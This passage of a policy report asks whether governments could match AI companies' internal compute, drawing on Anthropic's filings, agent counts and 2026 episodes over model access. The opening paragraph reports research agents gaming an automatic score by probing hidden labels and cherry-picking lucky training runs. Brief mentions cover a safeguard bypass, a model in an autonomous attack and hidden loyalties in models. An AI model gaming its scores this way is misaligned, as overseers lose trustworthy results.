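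An automatic score can also measure the wrong thing. In Anthropic's experiment, some agents worked out the hidden correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Others trained many versions of a model that differed only by chance and kept the one that scored highest. The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Running more agents against an imperfect score gives them more chances to exploit its flaws, so someone has to test the winning result on fresh data.

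### People and experiments

Agents still need help with long tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

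TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* summarises later figures from OpenAI that use a different measure, the share of tasks that agents finish without any intervention. For tasks of four to eight hours, that share rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. The share was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and TechRadar adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct.

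Suppose an agency's agents attempt 1,000 such tasks a day. At a 35% success rate, about 650 will fail or need help, and someone has to check the other 350 for hidden mistakes. If each task takes half an hour of a person's time, the agency needs more than 60 people to keep up. If it doubled its inference capacity, it would have to hire another 60 to avoid a backlog. The success rate is rising quickly, though, and an agency that staffs for 2026 rates could soon have more reviewers than it needs.

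Some work also needs computing power to train models. Anthropic's agents had to train a model to test each idea, and the $18,000 covers that training as well as the inference. The researchers chose small models partly so that each training run would take less than two hours. A comparable test on a frontier model would use far more accelerators for longer, so agents could think of ideas much faster than anyone could test them. A government that received only a generous inference quota could have its agents read, plan and write code for AI research, but they could run few of the experiments.

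### Which government tasks benefit

Finding weaknesses in software benefits the most from more inference compute. An agent can prove that a flaw is real by exploiting it on a test copy of the system, and different agents can search different programs independently. The government has so much software to search that more compute stays useful long after the returns on any one program have diminished. Repairing the flaws benefits somewhat less. Tests can catch a faulty repair, but a person still has to approve changes to a system that a hospital or a power company depends on. Large software migrations and mathematical problems with formal proofs also benefit from more compute, provided that the model has some chance of solving them.

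Testing a new model requires long runs but relatively few of them. An evaluator who stops each attempt at 2 million tokens may conclude that a model is harmless when a company employee could do damage with it by using more tokens. Testing still uses little compute compared with the company's own use. At AISI's average of about $10 per run, five attempts at each of the 71 hacking tasks in its suite would cost less than $4,000.

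More inference compute helps AI research a great deal where there is a trustworthy score and enough hardware for the experiments. When Anthropic extended its work with automated researchers in August 2026, it again chose problems that public benchmarks could measure. There is no comparable score for much of what a government would want to know about a company's model, such as whether somebody has trained a hidden loyalty into it.

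More inference compute does little for tasks that end in a judgement, such as advice on strategy, an assessment of a foreign leader's intentions or a draft regulation. A few attempts and some critical review help, but nobody can pick the best of a thousand assessments without already knowing the answer. Of the benchmarks measured, HealthBench is the most similar to these tasks. Longer runs hardly helped there, though a differently designed agent might have made better use of them.

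The first premise is therefore strong for hacking and AI research, two of the capabilities that worried Forethought. It is weak for strategy, where insiders with thousands of agents might have only a small advantage over an official with one. Weapons design probably falls in between, because agents can run thousands of simulations but someone still has to build and test the weapon.

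## How much compute companies spend on their own work

The second premise of the argument about scale depends on how companies divide their compute between customers and their own work. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts to sell shares to the public.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company must file before a public share sale, came out on 26 October 2026, and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. This is its largest expense and covers the chips, data centres and electricity for training and running models.

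Anthropic manages this compute as one shared pool. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* points out that the company does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and customers. Its accounts do limit what the split could be. Cost of revenue, which is what a company spends to provide the things it sells, was $2.38 billion. For Anthropic, this is mainly inference for paying customers. Even if all of it was spent on compute, paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the total. Tom's Hardware allows up to another $640 million for free users of Claude, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or about 66%, for training, research and the company's own use of its models.

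The table gives these figures in billions of dollars.

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All uses | 2.33 | 8.95 | 3.8 times |
| Paying customers (at most) | 1.02 | 2.38 | 2.3 times |
| Free users (at most) | 0.12 | 0.64 | 5.4 times |
| Training, research and internal use (at least) | 1.20 | 5.93 | 4.9 times |

If the cost of revenue included anything other than compute, such as support staff, the company's own share would be larger than 66%. On these estimates, about 70 cents of every additional dollar Anthropic spent on compute went to its own work.

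The customers' share fell even though their payments rose fourteenfold. Tom's Hardware attributes the low cost of serving them partly to greater efficiency and partly to a chip shortage that left Anthropic unable to meet demand. The shortage makes the division more informative, because Anthropic could have sold more inference by moving chips from research to customers but still kept about two thirds of its compute for itself.

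Anthropic's spending then jumped in the third quarter of 2026. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* gives $18.8 billion for the first nine months of the year, which puts the third quarter at about $9.9 billion, more than the whole first half. If Anthropic devoted the same share to its own work as before, that work took about $6.5 billion in the third quarter.

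That last figure is less certain than the ones for the first half. The third quarter's bill includes $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which costs "significantly more" than compute under multi-year deals, according to the first amendment (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Spending therefore grew faster than capacity. The customers' share may also have risen, because Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds the capacity it has booked in advance.

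Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.72 in the third. Higher compute prices are the more likely cause, though a shift of chips towards research could also explain the fall. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's adjusted operating margin shrank from 19% to 15%, largely because of the expensive short-term compute.

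### Estimates for OpenAI and for earlier years

OpenAI filed for its own share sale confidentially, so outsiders have to rely on estimates. Epoch AI has made estimates for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares them with Anthropic's accounts. Gan, an economist, models how a developer should divide its compute among improving its models, making them safer and serving customers.

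| Company and year | Share of compute spending on the company's own work | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about three quarters | Epoch AI estimate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | Epoch AI estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% | Epoch AI estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | at least 62%, including free users | company accounts |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 73%, including free users | company accounts |

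The two figures for Anthropic in 2025 are close, which gives some reason to trust Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI. However, Epoch AI estimates spending on research and development, while the figure from the accounts covers all compute spending that did not go to serving paying customers. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure that year, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*, so a 60% share would be about $4.4 billion.

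OpenAI's share fell between 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic's seems to have risen in 2026. A falling share does not necessarily mean less research. If OpenAI's total spending on compute grew by more than half between the two years, half of the 2025 total would be more than three quarters of the 2024 total. Gan also cautions that these shares change quickly and that they measure dollars. A dollar buys different amounts of computing depending on the chip and the contract, so the shares are only a rough guide to how many accelerators each kind of work uses.

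Still, in every estimate the company keeps at least half of its compute for its own work. If the second premise is only that companies don't use most of their compute to serve customers, the evidence supports it well.

### What counts as a company's own work

The argument about scale depends specifically on companies running their models at scale internally. None of these figures shows that they do, because the figures do not separate inference by internal agents from training and experiments.

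A company's own work includes the long training run that produces a new model, the many smaller runs in which researchers test ideas before a large run, and the testing of finished models for dangerous abilities. It also includes reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts a task many times and a program adjusts the weights to favour whatever worked. Generating those attempts is technically inference, but the output is used only to train the next version of the model. The company also runs agents that write code, look for flaws in software, or help its lawyers and accountants.

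Experiments probably take a large share of the compute that companies spend on their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave a single Claude agent access to the cluster, and it found the setting responsible in about two hours. The incident is meant to illustrate the agent's ability, but it also shows how much training Anthropic can have under way at one time.

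How much this gap in the figures matters depends on what the insiders might do. If they wanted to break into computer systems or plan a political strategy, the chips that run agents would help, but chips busy with a training run would not unless somebody stopped the run. If they wanted to build better AI, nearly all of the $5.93 billion of compute would be useful, since research agents also need training runs.

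Gan's model gives a sense of what research compute might be worth. It assumes that the pace of progress rises with the square root of the compute devoted to research:

pace of research ∝ √(research compute)

If progress scales with the square root of research compute, a government with a hundredth of a company's research compute would progress at a tenth of the company's pace, assuming equally good models and researchers. The square root is a modelling choice, and Gan also tries other values. With an exponent of 0.3, the government would progress at a quarter of the company's pace, and with an exponent of 1, at a hundredth. The company stays well ahead under all of these assumptions, and its lead would grow if its better models also sped up its research.

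Companies could fill most of the gap in the figures if they chose to. Gan cites earlier research which found that even a cloud provider, which only rents out the machines, can see whether a customer is using them for training or inference. The developer knows much more, and some proposals would require it to publish how it uses its compute.

### Agents inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence on internal agents is Anthropic's statement in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of that month, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, so the platform ran between five and six agents for every employee. The total is higher if staff also run agents on other platforms.

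This is large-scale use by the standards of most government offices. A testing team that ran 30 agents around the clock would have a thousandth as many. However, the count doesn't measure how much work each agent does or how long it waits. It also can't be applied to OpenAI or Google, which have different models and numbers of staff.

Anthropic's code output also suggests heavy use. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, up from over 80% in May. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* adds that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic's second-quarter figure was eight times, but for the typical engineer. A few people who direct very large numbers of agents would raise the average without changing the typical engineer's output, so the two figures may not show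 a fivefold rise in three months.

The amount of code an agent writes is a poor measure of the compute it uses, since it may read a hundred thousand tokens to change one line. Some of the code may also be unnecessary, so it is a poor measure of useful work too. In a poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff in March 2026, the median respondent thought the newest model let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, though the company believes the true figure was somewhat lower. These numbers show that internal use is heavy and growing, but they can't be used to work out how many accelerators it takes up.

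### What 30,000 agents might cost

Anthropic's nine-agent experiment offers a rough price, since it used about $18,000 of compute for a combined 800 hours of agents' work.

$18,000 ÷ 800 agent-hours = $22.50 per agent-hour

$22.50 × 8,760 hours in a year = about $197,000 per agent per year

$197,000 × 30,000 agents = about $5.9 billion per year

The total is an illustration, not an estimate of what Anthropic spends, and there are reasons to think it is too high. The $18,000 included training runs, which an agent that only writes code would not need. The researchers may also have valued the inference at customer prices, which are far above Anthropic's own costs. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents serving paying customers for each dollar of revenue. Ordinary internal agents may also use less compute, because many handle small jobs or sit idle between instructions.

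But a company's own agents could cost more per hour than the experiment's agents did. Those agents used Claude Opus 4.6, and a newer internal model may cost more to run. They also spent part of their 800 hours waiting for training runs to finish, so a coding agent that rarely waits could use more tokens per hour.

The table shows how much the two largest corrections change the answer. The last column compares three months' cost with the roughly $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter, because the count of agents dates from September.

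| Assumption | Cost per agent-hour | 30,000 agents for a year | Share of third-quarter compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experiment's rate | $22.50 | $5.9 billion | 15% |
| Agents half as busy | $11.25 | $3.0 billion | 7% |
| Company's cost is 15% of the price | $3.38 | $0.9 billion | 2% |
| Both corrections | $1.69 | $0.4 billion | 1% |

### Checking the result against the accounts

At the experiment's rate, 30,000 agents would cost $5.9 billion a year, or about $3.0 billion over six months. The six-month cost is half of the $5.93 billion that Tom's Hardware attributes to Anthropic's training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. The annual cost is close to that half-year figure only by coincidence.

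That total fits within the accounts, but it is hard to believe. It exceeds the $2.38 billion that Anthropic spent on serving all its paying customers, who brought in $16.3 billion. It would also mean spending about $1.1 million a year on agents for each employee. Anthropic may have run fewer agents in the spring than in September, which makes the comparison a little unfair. Even so, the experiment's rate is probably too high for an ordinary internal agent.

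Hardware figures suggest the same. NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per GB300 chip for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and at that rate 30,000 agents would need about 520 chips. At $22.50 per agent-hour, the agents on a single chip would cost about $1,300 an hour, far more than anyone pays to rent a chip. Anthropic's models may need much more hardware than DeepSeek's, but even with ten times as much per agent, 30,000 agents would need only about 5,200 chips.

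The agents in Anthropic's count therefore probably use a few percent of its compute, and perhaps less. Most of the rest of the compute it uses for its own work must go to training and experiments, along with any agents the count leaves out. This complicates the argument about scale. Anthropic does run agents in very large numbers, as the second premise requires, but they may need far less hardware than its total spending suggests. A government would need only a small fraction as much compute as Anthropic to match the 30,000 agents, but nearly as much to match the company's AI research.

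### Compute that a company could redirect

In an emergency or an attempt to seize power, insiders could use more compute than companies now use internally. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. Management could postpone a training run and use the chips to run agents.

At the experiment's rate of $22.50 an hour, the third quarter's compute could have run about 200,000 agents around the clock. A tenth of it could have run 20,000, or about 130,000 if the company's true cost is nearer $3.38 an hour. The company could thus multiply its number of agents by delaying some research for a few weeks, without adding chips or customers noticing, while an agency with a fixed quota has no such reserve.

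Several obstacles would slow any attempt to divert this pool of compute to running agents and make it expensive, but a determined management could overcome many of them. Chips arranged for one enormous training run may not work well for serving thousands of separate agents. In a passage that Gan cites, Anthropic warns investors that it may end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. Stopping a training run also delays the next model, on which the company's revenue depends. And someone would have to decide what 100,000 additional agents should do and check their work.

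This potential is growing quickly. CNN Chile reports that $69.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments, nearly all of them for compute and infrastructure, fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. That is about 75% more than a year of spending at the third quarter's pace. The agents' share of the pool may grow as well. The newsletter thezvi, in a commentary on the filing, identifies "closing the loop", meaning having AI develop its own successors, as the core of Anthropic's business plan. Rijo notes that the company tells investors in the amended filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, which would trigger additional safety rules. Companies have reason to warn investors about anything that might happen, so this is weak evidence about timing. It does show that Anthropic expects its agents to do much more of its research than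 they did when it counted 30,000 of them.

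## Whether compute or something else limits government use first

The third premise of the argument about scale is that governments cannot run frontier models as heavily as the companies do. Guaranteed capacity would help only if this is because governments lack compute. One way to check is to look at cases where an agency could not use a model, or feared losing access to it, and ask what the agency would have done with ten times the capacity. The United States had several such cases in 2026, most of them involving Anthropic.

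### The Mythos dispute

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own. The company considered it too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, mainly so that they could find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did.

The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, was soon using Mythos, according to two unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* about the NSA. One of them said other parts of the Pentagon were using it too. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian agencies, did not have the model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) about CISA reports that Anthropic had briefed the agency on what Mythos could do, but that CISA was not among the more than 40 organisations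 testing it. The Trump administration had cut CISA's capacity over the previous year, but it is unclear whether the cuts slowed the agency's efforts to get the model.

In late April, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which roughly 50 organisations already had. The White House objected. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives two reasons. Officials feared misuse, and unauthorised users had already got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Officials also feared that Anthropic did not have enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without making the model less useful to the government.

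The second reason is the closest thing to direct evidence that compute limits government use, but it is thinly sourced. The Next Web relies on a Bloomberg report that quotes one anonymous official. The Wall Street Journal had the story first, and according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, it reported that the White House adviser David Sacks and other officials believed Anthropic had less compute than its competitors. The officials were worried about what might happen, and neither account reports that any agency had already been slowed down or gives a figure for how much the agencies were using.

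They might worry because adding organisations could shrink each one's share of compute. If Anthropic had set aside a fixed number of chips for Mythos and every organisation used an equal share, going from 50 organisations to 120 would have cut each share by 58%. But Anthropic didn't have to keep the number of chips fixed, and the organisations probably differed greatly in how much they used.

Anthropic rejected the claim. A spokesperson said "Compute is not a constraint" in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, and added that the company was discussing with the government how to bring in more organisations. Axios printed an ellipsis after "constraint", so the quotation may omit a qualification.

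Six months later, Anthropic seemed to tell investors the opposite. In its October filing, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, it said that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", which presumably includes April.

Both statements could be true, because the filing describes the whole business and the spokesperson was talking about one model for a small number of customers. If each of the 70 new companies had run 100 Mythos agents around the clock, that would be 7,000 agents, about a quarter of the 30,000 that Anthropic had running on its main internal platform in September. If those 30,000 take up a few percent of Anthropic's compute, 7,000 more would take up around 1%, or perhaps 5% if Mythos needs several times as much hardware per agent. Anthropic keeps about two thirds of its compute for its own work, so it could free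 up that much by delaying some experiments.

Each statement also suited Anthropic at the time. In April, the company wanted permission to add customers, and in October it was selling shares, when unmet demand is good news for investors. The October filing deserves more trust because companies can be sued for misleading statements in a share offering. It also weakens the case that an agency's capacity was safe. When demand exceeds supply, each user's capacity depends on how the company divides its chips, and the government had no public guarantee of how much it would get.

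Officials also seem to have been right that Anthropic could not quickly buy enough compute to end a shortage. Tom's Hardware reports that the company books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and short-term compute costs more.

By late May, Glasswing had grown to roughly 200 organisations in 15 countries, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, which cites the trade publication CyberScoop. That is well over the 120 that White House officials had opposed. It is unclear whether the White House changed its mind or Anthropic went ahead without its consent. There is no public sign that the growth slowed the agencies down, though the NSA would be unlikely to disclose such a problem.

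The government later gained more control over the list. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report from July that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the organisations in their restricted cybersecurity programmes. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and the White House called participation voluntary. Officials could use such approval to limit the number of users competing for a scarce model or to keep the model from people they distrust, so it doesn't show which of the two reasons mattered more in April.

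Ten times the capacity would have made no difference to CISA, because it had no access. The NSA could have used more only if it was already reaching its limit. The officials' fear suggests that the NSA was at least using enough to notice a cut. The NSA episode is the only one that year in which compute was a plausible limit.

### The Pentagon's ban

By the time of the Mythos dispute, the Pentagon had already decided to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the department and was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

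The government did much more than cancel the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk on 27 February and 3 March. They also ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

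The ban did not stop the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, from starting to use Mythos Preview weeks later. The Pentagon's memo allowed limited waivers where a contract was necessary for national security, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Agencies outside the Pentagon also wanted the model. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement at George Washington University, told Axios that one agency's contract negotiation can become the policy of the whole administration, and that other agencies then look for exceptions because they do not want to be bound by a failed negotiation.

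Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled differently. On 27 August, the California court set aside the Pentagon's designation under one procurement law. That law defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and the court found that a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith did not fit the definition.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers "any person" who may manipulate how a product works. The judges held, two to one, that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. They accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes them. The dissenting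 judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, as the words around it in the statute do.

The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. The ruling may not be final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

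Ten times the inference capacity would not have helped a Pentagon office that had to remove Claude. An office with a waiver could have used the extra capacity, but only for the work the waiver covered. Anthropic's own terms also limited use, and more capacity does not help an agency do work for which it may not use the model.

National Law Review warns that the government could apply the appeals court's reasoning to any supplier that can update its software remotely or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Nearly every company that sells access to AI models over the internet can do both. A future administration could therefore exclude a company that had promised the government a large amount of capacity, and the affected agencies would be unable to use it.

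### The June suspension

In June, Anthropic released two models built on the same system. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 went only to trusted organisations and had fewer safeguards. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone.

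Accounts of the cause differ. In the best-supported one, reported in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House. Anthropic complained at the time that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It also argued that other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the researchers had made Fable 5 do.

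Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) gives a different explanation. It relays a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos 5. That claim comes from one unnamed person and is compatible with the Amazon account. Neither explanation involves a chip shortage.

The suspension lasted nearly three weeks. In late June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* adds that Anthropic blocked most uses of the Amazon technique and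 offered the government more early access to models that could affect national security. The government thus gained better access to models, but nothing in these accounts suggests that it asked for computing capacity.

Even the NSA lost some of its access to Mythos 5 because of a government decision, though it is unclear which one. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published on 23 June, linked the loss to the Pentagon's ban. A sister publication ran the same article as *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, which points instead to the events of 12 June. The timing makes the suspension the more natural explanation. But if Anthropic had shut off every user, no part of the NSA should have kept the model, so the ban may have determined which parts lost it.

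More capacity on Mythos 5 would not have helped anyone who could not log in, but more capacity on the older Mythos Preview could have. Breaking Defense reports that the NSA was apparently able to keep using Preview. With ten times its usual capacity on that model, an agency could have searched ten times as many programs or made more attempts on each. That could have made up for some of the loss, though the agency would still have missed the flaws that only the newer model could find.

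The order also covered foreign nationals working at Anthropic, so some of the company's own staff should have lost access to the models at the same time as its customers.

### Waiting for authorisation

A federal agency normally can't adopt a new cloud service until the service has passed a security review. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews services for unclassified work, and agencies rely on its authorisations.

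OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026. Kelley (2026) reported on 4 August, in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, that agencies could use the GPT-5.6 models through ChatGPT Enterprise, a business version of ChatGPT that already had FedRAMP authorisation. Agencies therefore got access 26 days after the public, or slightly sooner if the models went live before the article appeared.

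The cause of the 26-day delay is uncertain, and FedRAMP may not account for all of it. OpenAI may have had to wait for a review of the new models, or it may have moved them to its government service later than to its other products. It may also have held them back out of caution, because one of the models had taken part in an autonomous attack on another company's systems in July.

The delay adds to the lead that company staff already have. If that lead is about two months, as the America First Policy Institute estimated, an agency that waits almost another month after a model's release gets it nearly three months after company staff do.

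Ten times the capacity would have been useless during those 26 days, but it would have helped afterwards. If the agency had ten times the capacity it needed for each day's new work, it could clear a 26-day backlog in about three days while keeping up with new work. Extra capacity can therefore make up for a delay in work that can wait, such as searching old software for flaws, but not for a delay that lasts until a cyberattack is over.

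### Comparing the episodes

| Episode | What limited use | Who imposed the limit | Effect of ten times the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA without Mythos, April | No access | Unclear | None |
| NSA and Mythos Preview, April | Feared shortage of compute | Anthropic's supply of chips | More use, if the NSA was at its limit |
| Pentagon removal of Claude, from March | Procurement law and contract terms | The Pentagon and Anthropic | None without a waiver |
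| Suspension of Mythos 5, June | Export controls and perhaps the Pentagon's ban | The government | None on Mythos 5, some on the older model |
| GPT-5.6, July and August | Wait for an authorised service | Unclear | None at first, then a quick recovery |

Compute was a possible limit in one of the five cases, but the shortage was only feared. The government was largely responsible for the limits in two of the others. A law requiring companies to supply a model would not have stopped the Commerce Department from suspending it or the Pentagon from banning it, unless the law also restricted those departments.

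These cases probably make compute look less important than it is. Bans and lawsuits make news, but AI agents waiting in a queue at an agency don't, especially if the agency's work is secret. The interruptions were also fairly short. An agency that loses a model for three weeks and is short of capacity for the rest of the year is held back more by the shortage. The cases are good evidence that agencies can lose access for reasons unrelated to compute, but not of how often agencies with access run out of capacity.

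### Money, staff, data and classified networks

Money may run out before capacity does. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, according to IBTimes UK. An agent that writes 50 tokens per second produces 180,000 an hour:

180,000 tokens × $125 ÷ 1,000,000 = $22.50 an hour

That is about $197,000 a year for one agent that never stops, which happens to match the rate in Anthropic's nine-agent experiment. Input would add to the bill, and for agents that keep rereading long texts it could cost more than the output. Even without input costs, the Pentagon's $200 million contract with Anthropic would have paid for only about 1,000 such agents for a year. The Commerce Department's testing office could afford about 50 on its $10 million budget if it spent nothing on staff. Developers may let testers use their models for free, but an office that pays full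 price could not afford ten times the capacity.

People are even scarcer in some parts of the government. Nextgov, a publication that covers federal technology, reported in May 2026 that Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme, had set out the year before to hire 1,000 technologists and had so far hired 10. Agencies have other technical staff, but they need many of them to handle the models' output. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, across all the organisations using it. If each flaw took one person a day to confirm and repair, the work would occupy about 45 people for a year, or 450 if there were ten times as many findings. Agents can do some of the repairs but can't give the final approval.

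Limits on data access can also restrict an agency's use of AI. AI agents can search only the code and records that the agency is allowed to give them, and privacy or secrecy rules may forbid sending that material to a company's servers. An agency with a large quota for a commercial service may then have few lawful uses for it.

Much of the most sensitive data sits on classified networks, which are separate from the public internet. A model has to run on approved computers inside such a network, so spare chips in a company's commercial data centres do not help directly. Once officials approve a model, compute can therefore become the limit, because capacity depends on how many suitable chips are already inside the network. Adding more takes longer than raising a customer's rate limit.

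### When compute is the binding constraint

Compute is the limit when an agency has lawful access to a model on the network where it works, can pay for more use, and has enough people or automatic checks to handle the output. The work also has to benefit from more agents or longer runs, and the company providing the model has to be short of chips, since otherwise it could raise the agency's quota.

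The NSA probably came closest to meeting these conditions in the spring of 2026. It had a large budget and some access to a scarce model despite the ban. Its work includes searching for software flaws, the task that gains most from more inference. Senator Mark Warner said in June that General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA, had told him about an authorised test on the government's own networks. According to Warner, as reported by IBTimes UK, Mythos broke into almost all of the classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours".

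The story is second-hand, but an attack that succeeds within hours suggests that the NSA had enough computing capacity for that test. The follow-up could use much more, because the agency would have to find the remaining flaws, check the repairs, and retest everything whenever the software or the model changed. It would also want to do this on many systems at once.

CISA would have needed access before compute could limit its use. An office that writes regulations might never need more than a modest quota. For most civilian agencies, authorisation, staff and money are likely to limit use before compute does. The third premise therefore holds for only a small group of agencies, mainly those that do cybersecurity and intelligence work. That group includes the agencies best placed to counter company insiders with thousands of hacking agents.

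The group of agencies limited mainly by compute could grow, because an agency removes a limit on its demand for compute whenever it obtains an authorisation, hires reviewers or automates its checks. Better models may have the same effect by needing less supervision. These changes can come much faster than new chips. The Commerce Department ended the June suspension with a letter, whereas Anthropic books most of its capacity more than a year in advance. An agency that arranges for more compute only once it is the main problem could be short of it for a long time.

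## Reserving capacity on the companies' own computers

Most of the accelerators that can run a frontier model belong to its developer or to a cloud company that rents machines to the developer. An agency that wants more capacity soon will probably have to get it from these companies. It can buy a reserved allocation, which is capacity set aside for one user. It can also pay for the right to call on capacity in an emergency, or ask for capacity in return for federal land, permits or loans. By law, the president can also force companies to fill the government's orders first.

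### Buying in advance

An agency that buys in advance pays for a fixed rate of output over a fixed term, for instance 10,000 output tokens per second for three years. The seller then has that much less capacity for other customers. Amazon and Google already sell released models this way. A contract for internal models would also have to specify what happens when the company moves to a new model, because it takes more chips to produce 10,000 tokens per second with a larger model.

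A deal between two AI companies gives an idea of the price. In May 2026, SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, agreed to rent some of its computing capacity to Anthropic. According to a passage of SpaceX's share-sale filing reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, except for a reduced fee in the first two months.

$1.25 billion × 12 = $15 billion a year, or about $41 million a day

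The Pentagon's $200 million contract with Anthropic would have paid for about five days of the SpaceX capacity, and the annual budget of the Commerce Department's testing office would pay for six hours. But an agency could do a lot with one percent of that capacity, which would cost $12.5 million a month. At $3.38 an hour per agent, the rough estimate above of Anthropic's own cost, that would keep about 5,000 agents running around the clock. The price covers only the machines, so the agency would also have to pay a developer to use its model.

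Either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. The 35 months at the full fee total about $44 billion, but neither company is ever bound to more than about $3.75 billion of that. A government agency that copied this contract would be guaranteed the machines for only three months, after which SpaceX could take them back to train Grok. For a longer guarantee, the agency would need a seller that gives up the right to end the contract early, and it would probably have to pay extra for that.

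### Why late buyers get less

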